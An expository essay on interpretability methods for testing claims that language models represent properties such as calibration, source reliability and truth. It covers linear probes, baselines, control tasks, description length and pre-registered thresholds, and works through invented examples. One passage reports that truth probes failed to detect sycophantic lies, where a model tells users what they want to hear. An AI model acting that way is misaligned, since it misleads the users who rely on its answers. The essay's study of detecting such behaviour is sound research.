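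Calibration also doesn't determine the right probability for any one event. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, although the two disagree every day. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, argues that the risk of a single event is always relative to some body of information. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that, except under trivially loose standards, no test on finite data can verify that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated on each individual prediction. This is because each exact situation typically occurs only once, so the tester sees only one outcome for it.

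An activation can still carry a probability estimate, such as the chance that the answer the model is about to give is right. The tester then labels each answer "right" or "wrong", decodes estimates from many activations, and checks whether they are calibrated. But the result depends as much on the probe as on the model. Fitting a standard logistic regression with an intercept makes its average prediction equal the share of right answers in its training data, whatever probabilities the model itself would have given.

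An activation can also encode an author's track record, because the record differs from one text to another. The label should come from comparing the author's stated probabilities with how often the events happened. *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative* warns against using the correlation between confidence and accuracy instead, because it can vary widely even when calibration is perfect. The correlation is undefined for an author who always states 90%.

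A probe cannot decode whether the model itself is well calibrated overall, because that label has the same value for every input. A tester would need a label that varies across inputs, such as how overconfident the model is on each subject.

### The other choices, and two templates

Besides the property and its labels, the claim must specify the population of inputs it covers. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the word analogies in one evaluation but under 30% in a larger benchmark (Lee et al.). A probe for source reliability that works on political news could similarly fail on medical abstracts. The claim must also specify the exact model, layer and token position. "The middle layers" is too vague because it gives the tester a dozen or more chances to get a positive result.

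A decodability claim then has to specify the kind of probe, the baselines and the threshold. Baselines matter because the probe itself learns from labels, and on some tasks probes trained on random labels have done about as well as probes trained on real ones. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) proposes comparing the probe's score with the score on labels produced by a different rule. The paper's condition for a fair comparison is roughly that the alternative labels are at least as easy to predict as the real ones. Otherwise the score might be higher on the real labels only because they are easier for the probe to predict.

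A causal claim has to specify which output should change. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed models the results of 64 coin tosses and measured two outputs: the probability the model gave to heads as the next token, and its estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. An ideal observer would give the same percentage for both. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the share of heads in the record by 10 points raised the next-token probability by about 7 points. But across the three smallest models, including that one, the same change raised the estimate by only 0.2 to 3 points. A tester who measured only the estimate would have concluded that the record hardly affected the model.

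Li and colleagues also separate a belief's current prediction from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief counts as. Source reliability could affect either. For example, a model might give the same answer whether it came from a reliable or an unreliable source, but abandon the unreliable source's answer after much less new evidence.

The remaining parts of a causal claim are the intervention and its size, comparison interventions such as pushes of the same size in random directions, and a limit on side effects. Both claims must also include the result that would count against them. The tester fills in the parts in italics below.

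**Decodability claim**

> A *kind of probe* trained on activations from *layer* of *model* at *token position* predicts *property, as given by these labels*, on *unseen inputs from this population*. It scores at least *threshold* on *measure of success* and beats *baselines* by at least *margin*. The claim fails if *result*.

**Causal claim**

> In *model*, on *inputs*, applying *intervention* of *size* to activations from *layer* at *token position* changes *output* in *direction* by at least *amount*. This change exceeds the change from *comparison interventions* by at least *margin*, and *side effect* stays below *limit*. The claim fails if *result*.

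### A constructed example: how well calibrated a forecaster is

Suppose the claim is "the model represents how well calibrated a forecaster is". This example is invented, including the forecasters and the results. Each input is one forecaster's record of ten forecasts, all with the same stated probability and each followed by a note of whether the event happened.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Events that happened | Stated minus observed | Brier score | Label |
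| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avery | 90% | 9 of 10 | 0 points | 0.09 | Calibrated |
| Blake | 90% | 6 of 10 | +30 points | 0.33 | Miscalibrated |
| Casey | 50% | 5 of 10 | 0 points | 0.25 | Calibrated |
| Drew | 60% | 9 of 10 | −30 points | 0.18 | Miscalibrated |
| Ellis | 60% | 6 of 10 | 0 points | 0.24 | Calibrated |

Avery, Blake and Casey show that calibration differs from both confidence and accuracy. Avery and Blake are equally confident, but only Avery is calibrated. Casey is calibrated too, even though Casey's predicted events happen less often than Blake's.

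They are not enough for an experiment, though. Blake's stated probability exceeds the observed share, and the difference is a weighted sum of the two numbers. If the activations carry the two numbers along separate directions, a linear probe can subtract one from the other even if the model never compares them. The probe would then separate Blake from Avery and Casey, and the tester would credit the model with a comparison that only the probe had made.

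Drew and Ellis close this gap. Together with Avery and Blake they cover every combination of 90% or 60% stated with nine or six events happening. For any score $s$ that is a weighted sum of those two numbers,

$$s(\text{Avery}) + s(\text{Ellis}) = s(\text{Blake}) + s(\text{Drew}) .$$

No cut-off can then separate the two calibrated forecasters from the two miscalibrated ones. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the AUROC of any such score is exactly 0.5. The Brier score would be a bad label here because Drew is miscalibrated but gets a better one than Casey or Ellis.

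So that hedging doesn't predict the label, the tester writes half the records of each kind with phrases like "I'm certain" and the other half with phrases like "I could be wrong". The tester also randomizes the names and the order of successes, and makes half the records of each kind about weather and half about football. The label describes the record, not the forecaster's underlying skill, because luck has a large effect on the results of only ten forecasts. A forecaster whose 50% forecasts come true half the time in the long run will get exactly five out of ten only about a quarter of the time.

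The tester trains the probe on records like those of Avery, Blake, Drew and Ellis. The test records belong to new forecasters who state 80% or 50%, and for whom eight or five events happen, again in every combination. Records like Casey's therefore appear only in the test, so a probe that has just memorised the four training combinations should fail.

The first baseline is the same kind of probe given only the stated probability, the number of events that happened and whether there is hedging. The second is a probe on the same activations with an unrelated label of the same structure: whether the record combines either a high stated probability with weather or a low one with football. This baseline shows how well a probe can read an arbitrary combination, since a large activation might carry many of them as a by-product.

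**The decodability claim, filled in**

> A logistic regression trained on model M's layer 16 activations at the last token of each record separates calibrated from miscalibrated records in a test set of 400. Its AUROC is at least 0.75 and exceeds that of both baselines by at least 0.10. The claim passes if the 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC and both margins lie entirely above these thresholds. It fails if any interval lies entirely below its threshold, and the result is otherwise inconclusive.

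An AUROC of 0.58, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.64, would be a failing result. If another probe at the same layer and token predicted the number of successful forecasts almost perfectly, the activations there would carry the forecaster's success rate but show no sign of a linearly decodable comparison between that rate and what the forecaster had stated. This result would apply only to layer 16 and that token, and calibration might still be decodable elsewhere.

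To test the causal claim, the tester adds one more forecast at the forecaster's usual level and asks the model for its own probability that the event will happen. A model that uses calibration should roughly repeat Avery's 90% and Ellis's 60%, but answer well below 90% for Blake and well above 60% for Drew. If the model repeats the forecaster's number every time, it is not using calibration on this task, and the claim fails before any intervention.

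The intervention adds a direction to the model's activations: the mean for calibrated records minus the mean for miscalibrated ones. Stated probability, success rate and hedging have the same averages in both groups, so adding this direction does not simply increase one of them. If the intervention makes later layers process Blake's record as calibrated, the model's answer should rise towards 90%, and the same change for Drew should lower it towards 60%.

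**The causal claim, filled in**

> Adding the mean-difference direction to model M's layer 16 activations, once and at full length, from the last token of the record onwards, moves the model's answer towards the forecaster's stated probability. The answer moves by an average of at least 10 percentage points on new records like Blake's, and by at least the same average on new records like Drew's. In both cases, this average shift is at least 5 percentage points larger than the shift from each of ten random directions of the same length. The model's answer to "How many of the ten events happened?" changes in at most 5% of records. The claim fails if any of these conditions is not met.

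Suppose the unmodified model answers 70% for Blake and 80% for Drew. If the intervention changes these answers to 84% and 66%, the result supports the claim. If the intervention changes them to 84% and 92%, the claim fails, because the direction seems to raise the model's probabilities regardless of who is forecasting. A tester who had used only overconfident forecasters like Blake would have counted the rise from 70% to 84% as a success.

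If both claims pass their tests, that would be evidence that Harding's criteria of Information and Use are met. Testing Harding's Misrepresentation criterion would require a further claim about records whose calibration the model gets wrong.

### Fixing the claims before the experiment

Suppose the probe fails at layer 16, but the tester then tries every layer and finds an AUROC of 0.77 at layer 23. Reporting layer 23 as a success would be misleading. If each of 32 layers had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the layers were independent, at least one would pass 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Trying several token positions, labels, probes or rules for excluding records also raises the chance of a lucky pass. The tester can instead use some records to choose the layer, write the claim down,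 and then test it on records not used to make that choice.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, shows how much a test's result can depend on choices the prediction leaves open. Mao predicted that as a software tool's failures became rarer, models would explain each one at greater length, until the failures became so rare that the explanations collapsed. Data pooled across five ways of prompting showed no such pattern. Mao then split the data and found the predicted rise when the prompt required an explanation immediately after each failure. Those explanations peaked at 28.4 words when 5% of calls failed, then levelled off at 17 to 19 words for the rarest failures instead of collapsing. Mao concludes that the original thesis was under-specified, which seems right, since this way of prompting fits the hypothesis best. But Mao singled it out after seeing the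 pooled result, so the revised thesis needs new data. If Mao had specified it beforehand, the same data would have confirmed the rise and counted against the collapse.

Cut-offs need to be set in advance for the same reason. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses such a cut-off can't be quietly reworded into a weaker one. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a gain of 6.4 percentage points fell short of the required 8.25, and the verdict is "unclear". Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, count a gain of 9.6% as a failure because they had required 10%.

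The difference between 9.6% and 10% is unimportant, and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so a tester should publish the number along with the verdict. A middle zone between yes and no also helps. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) sets bands in advance. For one of its measures, an estimate of at least 0.30 is a clear yes, a 95% upper bound below 0.10 is a clear no, and everything else is in between. Before the main run, the project stored a hash of its plan, a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. According to the paper, this record is self-attested, and there is outside proof only that the plan existed before the grading. Using a public registry would be more convincing.

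Researchers can still explore before they test. Li and colleagues explored smaller models, derived seven predictions from what they found, and fixed those predictions before running the larger models. Readers need to be able to tell exploration from testing, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) has useful definitions. It labels an analysis exploratory if nobody fixed a decision rule in advance, and post hoc if the researchers formulated the statement after seeing the result. Plans also sometimes change for practical reasons. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) used a simpler statistical model than planned because the researchers lacked the software for the original one, and it reported both the change and the predictions that had failed.

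Fixing a claim in advance does little good if the test would pass even when the claim is false. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that the hypothesised mechanism is absent. In the forecaster example, the tester can check this by deleting the outcomes from every record, keeping the labels, and rerunning the whole procedure. Without the outcomes, nothing in the text should distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a miscalibrated one, so the probe should get an AUROC of about 0.5. If it reaches 0.75, something else in the records reveals the label, and the tester has to fix the records before using them to test the claim.

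## Testing linear decodability

Training a linear probe takes a few lines of code. Most of the work in testing a decodability claim is preparing the texts, because a probe will use anything that predicts the label. If the reliable outlets in a sample write longer articles, cover more politics or print more true statements, a probe that seems to detect reliability can actually be detecting length, topic or truth.

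### Building and splitting the texts

Suppose the property is whether a text describes its source as reliable. The tester invents a newspaper and writes four versions of one passage, with either verb and either number:

> Auditors *upheld / rejected* *46 / 4* of the Harwick Ledger's last 50 stories. The Ledger reports that the bridge will close in May.

In four versions of a text, auditors upheld 46 of the Ledger's stories, rejected 4, rejected 46, or upheld 4. The Ledger is labeled reliable in the first two and unreliable in the last two. All four versions have the same topic and length. They also end with the same claim, so its truth can't differ between them. Each verb and each number appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. The tester then repeats this with several hundred other names and claims.

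The next step is to divide the texts into a training set and a test set. Splitting at random by sentence is a mistake if related texts share a label. In a collection of real articles, for example, all articles from one outlet have the same reliability label. A random split puts articles from that outlet in both sets, so the probe can predict the label from the outlet's name or house style. Splitting by outlet prevents this. As with the forecasters' records, the invented passages in the test set also need new wording, such as "confirmed" and "retracted", and new numbers, so that the probe can't rely on memorised training combinations. Azaria and Mitchell split their true and false statements by topic, training on five topics and testing on the sixth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reran that experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same results.

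The tester then runs the model on every text and stores the activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) store the activation at the final token in every layer, because the final position can draw on the whole statement. All their statements end in a full stop, so the token itself doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object that nobody knows in advance where a model represents the relevant information. Their probe receives the activations at all the tokens and learns which ones to use.

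### Fitting and scoring the probe

Three kinds of linear probe are common. A logistic probe turns the weighted sum into a probability,

$$q(z = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}} ,$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and offset $c$ that give the lowest average loss on the training labels, plus a penalty on large weights. A ridge probe does the same for a numerical property, such as the share of an outlet's stories that hold up, using squared error as the loss. The mean-difference probe needs no fitting: its weights are the average activation with the property minus the average activation without it.

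The penalty matters because there are often more weights than texts. For their simplest task, Poulis and colleagues had 1,116 training statements, while each activation in their main model had 4,096 components. A linear probe with that many weights can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its training score is no evidence that the property is linearly decodable. The tester should choose the size of the penalty using some training groups set aside for that purpose, and use the test groups only once, at the end.

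A mean-difference probe is less prone to overfitting, but it can miss information that a logistic probe would find. Suppose an activation has two components, $(z + t,\ t)$, where $z$ is 1 for reliable sources and −1 for unreliable ones, and $t$ depends on the topic and is −3, 0 or 3. With balanced topics, the mean difference is $(2, 0)$, so the probe uses only the first component. Its scores mix reliability with topic, and its AUROC is 0.67. A logistic probe can learn the weights $(1, -1)$, which subtract the topic and leave $z$, for an AUROC of 1.

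An AUROC far below 0.5 on the test groups means that the probe's scores are related to the label but rank the texts backwards. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole groups, because 400 articles from 20 outlets contain much less independent evidence about reliability than 400 articles from 400 outlets.

### From the probe's loss to information

The probe's average loss also gives a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about the property. Write $Z$ for the label, $h$ for the activation and $q$ for the probe's probabilities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the expected loss, also known as the cross-entropy, into two parts:

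$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(Z \mid h)\bigr] = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h))\bigr] .$$

The first part, $H(Z \mid h)$, is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who makes perfect use of the activation. The second is the cost of the probe's imperfection, which is the divergence between the true probabilities $p$ and the probe's. A divergence can't be negative, so the expected loss is at least $H(Z \mid h)$. The mutual information $I(Z; h)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty afterwards, so

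$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(Z \mid h)\bigr] .$$

If half the texts describe reliable sources, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.35 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.65 bits about reliability. If 90% of the sources were reliable, $H(Z)$ would be only 0.47 bits, and the lower bound would be 0.12 bits for the same loss. Most software computes the loss with natural logarithms, which gives nats instead of bits. A loss of 0.35 nats is about 0.50 bits, which would lower the first bound from 0.65 to 0.50 bits.

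The bound holds for the expected loss over the whole population, which the tester can only estimate from a sample. Suppose the test set has 400 independent texts and the losses on individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. The standard error of the average is 0.03 bits, so a measured loss of 0.35 bits is compatible with a true loss between about 0.29 and 0.41 bits, which puts the bound between about 0.59 and 0.71 bits. With only 25 texts, the range would be four times as wide.

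Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound on the information the activations carry about the property. They reject the worry that a powerful probe might "learn the task" instead of finding information in the activations, because the two are the same in terms of information.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument has an awkward consequence. The model computes its activations from the text, and processing can't add information about the label, so the activations never carry more of it than the text does. In the Harwick passages, the verb and the number together determine the label. Any activation that preserves both therefore carries the full 1 bit about reliability, even if the model never computes what auditors upholding 4 stories out of 50 implies about reliability.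 A claim that the model represents reliability should require more. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal account of how easy the information is to extract, and one simple way to include ease in the claim is to require that a linear probe can extract it.

### What "linear" adds

The best-known formal account of linear representation is by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It starts from pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The hypothesis can then mean three things, as Lee and colleagues set out:

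- Subspace: the differences between the members of each pair all lie in a shared subspace, in the simplest case along one direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept.

A decodability claim needs only the measurement version of the linear representation hypothesis. Park and colleagues prove that the three versions agree if one measures angles and lengths with what they call the causal inner product instead of the ordinary dot product. Experiments on LLaMA-2 support this for concepts such as gender and the translation of English words into French. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, whose output feeds directly into the scores for the next token. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction a probe finds at layer 16 of 32 is also a good direction for steering. *The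 Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers an explanation for why linear probes so often succeed in networks that are far from linear. Some parts of a transformer read the residual stream through weighted sums, including attention heads when they copy information between positions and the final step that scores each token. If such a part reads a feature as $w \cdot h$, the sum must be the same in every context where the feature has the same value, whatever else differs. The information about the feature therefore has to lie along $w$ in all of those contexts. The theorem assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, so it doesn't show whether the model reads source reliability that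 way. Feed-forward networks also read the residual stream, and they can combine its components nonlinearly.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its usual linear final step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations fed into that network reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and then the linear probe succeeded too.

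So a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, or even that the model doesn't use it. The information could be present in a nonlinear form, as in this experiment, or at another layer or token. The probe may also have had too few training texts. Lee and colleagues list several features that researchers have found in shapes other than a straight line, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that some of their 16 models may need nonlinear probes for truth. After a negative result, a tester can try a nonlinear probe, but its success would be weaker evidence that the model represents the property, because the probe might combine the verb and number in the Harwick passages even if the model doesn't.

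### What each baseline rules out

Even a linear probe can learn a property from its training labels that the model doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag, so "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

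A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate at tagging, but the second could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

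Control tasks suit properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. For source reliability, the closest equivalent is to give each outlet a random label. But if the tester puts different outlets in the training and test sets, no probe can do better than chance on these labels, because it wasn't trained on the test outlets. Selectivity then adds no information, because the split already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorizing each outlet's label.

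*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a more useful control. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the activations and success. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, with average margins in AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. A tester could likewise shuffle reliability labels among articles on the same topic. If the score hardly fell, the probe was detecting topic rather than reliability.

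For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values ten times and reports how much smaller the probe's error is than its average error when trained on the shuffled values. For example, if a probe misjudges outlets' accuracy by 6 points on average, and by 15 points when trained on shuffled values, its error is 60% smaller.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure of probes. It tested a probe that works by adding a learned prompt to the model. The probe got 74% on random tags for words, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested that it was more selective than this. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that activations can't contain the information needed for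 random labels. That assumption is doubtful, because an activation usually identifies its word, and the random tag depends only on the word.

High selectivity doesn't show that a probe has found the intended property. A probe for reliability might really be detecting professional prose, and it would still be highly selective because prose style predicts the real labels and not the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, therefore overrates high selectivity when it takes it to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property.

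#### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes a probe to learn the labels, as well as how well the probe eventually predicts them. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, which takes fewer bits when the predictions are better.

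Take 1,000 balanced labels, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block costs 1 bit per label, because there is no probe yet. If the probe learns quickly, the later blocks might cost 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 bits per label, for a total of

$$100 + 80 + 100 + 210 = 490 \text{ bits} .$$

For another property, the probe might learn slowly, at 1, 0.9 and 0.6 bits per label, for a total of 740 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 texts, but the first property is easier to extract.

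Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's initial vector for each word, before the model takes context into account.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
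| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the activations represent the random tags better. Description length is shorter for the real tags in every layer. It also stayed stable across ten probe sizes and depths, while accuracy did not. Description length is therefore a good supplement to AUROC for testing a claim about reliability, especially when two layers or two labels get similar scores. It does not detect confounds, since prose style could be as easy to learn as reliability.

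#### An untrained model, the text alone and the model's own output

A tester can check whether the decoded information comes from training by running the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. Belinkov reports that probes often decode a surprising amount from such models. This can happen because an untrained network still turns different texts into different activations, and its random feed-forward layers mix the words in many arbitrary ways. Some of these mixtures will happen to depend on the combination of verb and number in the Harwick passages, and a linear probe can pick them out. If the probe does no better on the trained model's activations, its success is no evidence of what the model has learned.

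A classifier that sees only the text tests whether surface cues predict the label. The simplest version counts words and ignores their order. On the Harwick passages it should get an AUROC of 0.5, because no single word predicts the label, and a higher score would mean that the passages were constructed incorrectly. On real articles it may do very well, for example because tabloids use more exclamation marks. The probe should then beat it by a clear margin, or the tester should find articles in which the cue points to the wrong label. This baseline must stay simple because all the information that the activations carry about the label comes from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. Belinkov treats a model trained specifically for the task as an upper bound, not as a baseline.

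The last comparison is between the probe and the model's output. It matters most for probes of a model's confidence in its own answers. If the probability of "yes" in response to "Is this source reliable?" separates the labels as well as the probe does, the probe hasn't found anything that the output doesn't already show. In the original truth experiments, which Servedio and colleagues reran, comparing the probabilities of answers to a question about each statement gave about 56% accuracy on average, against 83% for the best layer's probes on Llama 2-7b. For a fair comparison, a tester should compare AUROCs, or fit a cut-off for the output on the probe's training texts. Judging Villuri and colleagues' model only by its answers, which were all YES, would have missed the information in its logits.

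### Whether the model or the probe learned the property

Each of these baselines rules out one rival explanation. Jin and Rinard wanted a more general test that directly measures how much of a probe's accuracy is due to what the model learned from its training data. In principle, one could train a second model on data in which the property works differently and see how well the same probe does on that model. Training a second large model for every probe would be too expensive, so they change the probe's labels instead.

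They demonstrated the method on a 350-million-parameter model they had trained from scratch on short programs. Each program steers a robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn left". The training texts included the robot's starting grid, its final grid and the program, but not the grids in between. They tested whether the model had learned to track the robot's intermediate positions.

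A probe might decode these positions from the activations even if the model had not tracked them, because the activations contain the commands and the probe could learn to execute them. Jin and Rinard therefore trained a second set of probes on positions from an alternative world in which the commands had swapped meanings. For example, "turn right" turned the robot left. Executing commands is equally hard in both worlds, so a probe that executes the commands itself should score about the same on both sets of positions. If the model has learned the real meanings, the real positions should be easier to decode. The real positions were easier to decode for all three kinds of probe, including the linear one.

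Nonlinear probes had a smaller advantage over the alternative labels where their raw accuracy was higher. Some intermediate positions came at points in the program where the model had seen final grids during training, and others at points where it had not. The probes were 52–58% accurate at the unfamiliar points and 48–51% accurate at the familiar ones, but their advantage was only 4–7 percentage points at the unfamiliar points, compared with 12–15 at the familiar ones. More of the accuracy at the unfamiliar points therefore came from the probes themselves.

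This is the cleanest available way to separate the model's contribution from the probe's, but Jin and Rinard concede that many properties have no suitable alternative. For example, it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Source reliability has no obvious alternative when it concerns the reputations of real newspapers, but for invented records a tester can define another rule of the same form, like the second baseline label in the forecaster example. There is no reason to think that label comes from the model's training data, so using it only approximates Jin and Rinard's test.

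### Probes for truth on new kinds of text

Researchers have tested probes for the truth of statements more thoroughly than almost any others, and the results show that a probe can succeed in some tests without supporting a general claim. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell's probes separated true from false statements on topics absent from their training data, and Marks and Tegmark found that simple linear probes could do so too. The first evidence of this limit was that probes failed on negated statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein helped to show.

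Poulis and colleagues traced that failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A simple interpretation is that the early layers encode whether the city and the country belong together, but not yet the effect of "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms.

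A small example shows how a probe can fail this badly even if a general direction for truth exists. Suppose the first component of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with the signs reversed if the statement contains "not". A mean-difference probe trained on statements without "not" gets the weights $(2, 4)$. It gives a true statement a score of 10 and a false one −10. A true negated statement has the activation $(1, -2)$ and scores −6, while a false one scores 6, so the probe ranks negated statements backwards. Training on both forms gives the weights $(2, 0)$, which separate true from false statements in both. Poor transfer from one kind of text to another is therefore evidence against that probe, not against every direction, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also notes.

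Other failures are harder to repair. Poulis and colleagues tested whether probes could judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The information was therefore available, but along a different direction from the one that worked for the easier task. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, also changed the direction for simple facts, making it almost orthogonal to the original. A claim about where a model represents truth or reliability should therefore also specify the prompt.

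*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern on seven data sets. Its probes for answer correctness transferred only between similar tasks, and the directions for different tasks were mostly orthogonal. The failed transfer is the stronger evidence because near-orthogonality is common. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), superficial changes in how a statement was presented degraded probe performance across several kinds of probe, model and data set.

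Probes seem to generalize better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the failures they found on counting may not extend to today's strongest models. But probes can also fail to generalize in large models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested Llama-3.3-70B, and its probes had AUROCs above 0.95 within each data set. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The probe directions were more similar in models that hadn't yet been trained to be chatbots, which suggests that this training had separated them.

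#### More realistic falsehoods

Another weakness of the early data sets was that many of their false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could detect such statements by their improbability alone. Servedio and colleagues built a harder set, using the model's own probabilities to choose plausible falsehoods. Probes trained on the old statements were 74% accurate on the new ones at the best layer of Llama 2-7b, compared with 83% on the old ones. This suggests that improbability explained only part of the original result.

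They then studied sentences the model had written itself. They asked it each trivia question ten times, had another language model mark the answers, and kept the questions it got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers, with training and test questions from separate sources, averaged 59% accuracy at the best layer, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The drop probably has several causes. The marking may contain errors, and the model was unsure about the selected questions. Selecting them this way also removes a confound present in most data sets. Each question contributes roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe can't improve its accuracy by detecting which questions are hard. Some of the impressive results on other data sets may depend on detecting hard questions. For anyone who wants to flag a model's errors, the 59% is more relevant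 than the 83%, though it comes from a small model that is now several generations old.

#### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Nearly all these probes are trained with only two labels, true and false, which are based on what people know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is. In that case, labelling the activation "false" trains the probe on a fact the model doesn't represent. A probe with two labels also has to score unfamiliar statements on a scale from false to true, so a middling score could mean either mixed evidence or no information.

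"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" trained probes with a third label, "neither", for statements that the model has no basis to judge. Across the 16 models tested, the signal for "neither" was distinct from the signals for true and false. The signals for true and false were also not always opposites, so a low score for truth did not always mean a high score for falsehood. The signals were usually clearest in the third quarter of a model's layers. The paper also warns that a probe's output is often not a calibrated probability, and it uses conformal prediction to let the probe withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak.

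A model may have learned that one newspaper is careful and another is careless, but have no information about a third. A probe trained only on "reliable" and "unreliable" sources will still score the third newspaper, and the tester can't tell from a low score whether the model represents that newspaper as unreliable or has no information about it. Adding invented newspapers with no stated record, with a third label, would let the tester check whether the activations distinguish the two cases.

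## Removing or exchanging the information to test whether the model uses it

Even if a probe beats all of these baselines, an intervention is needed to show that the model uses the information the probe found. If the model uses reliability to decide how much weight to give a claim, removing the information about reliability should change the weight it gives to the Harwick Ledger's report, but not its answers to unrelated questions, such as what the report is about. The tester can also exchange the information by inserting an activation from a passage about an unreliable source while the model processes a passage about a reliable one. The model should then treat the reliable source as unreliable.

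### Erasing a property

The simplest erasure removes a single direction $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

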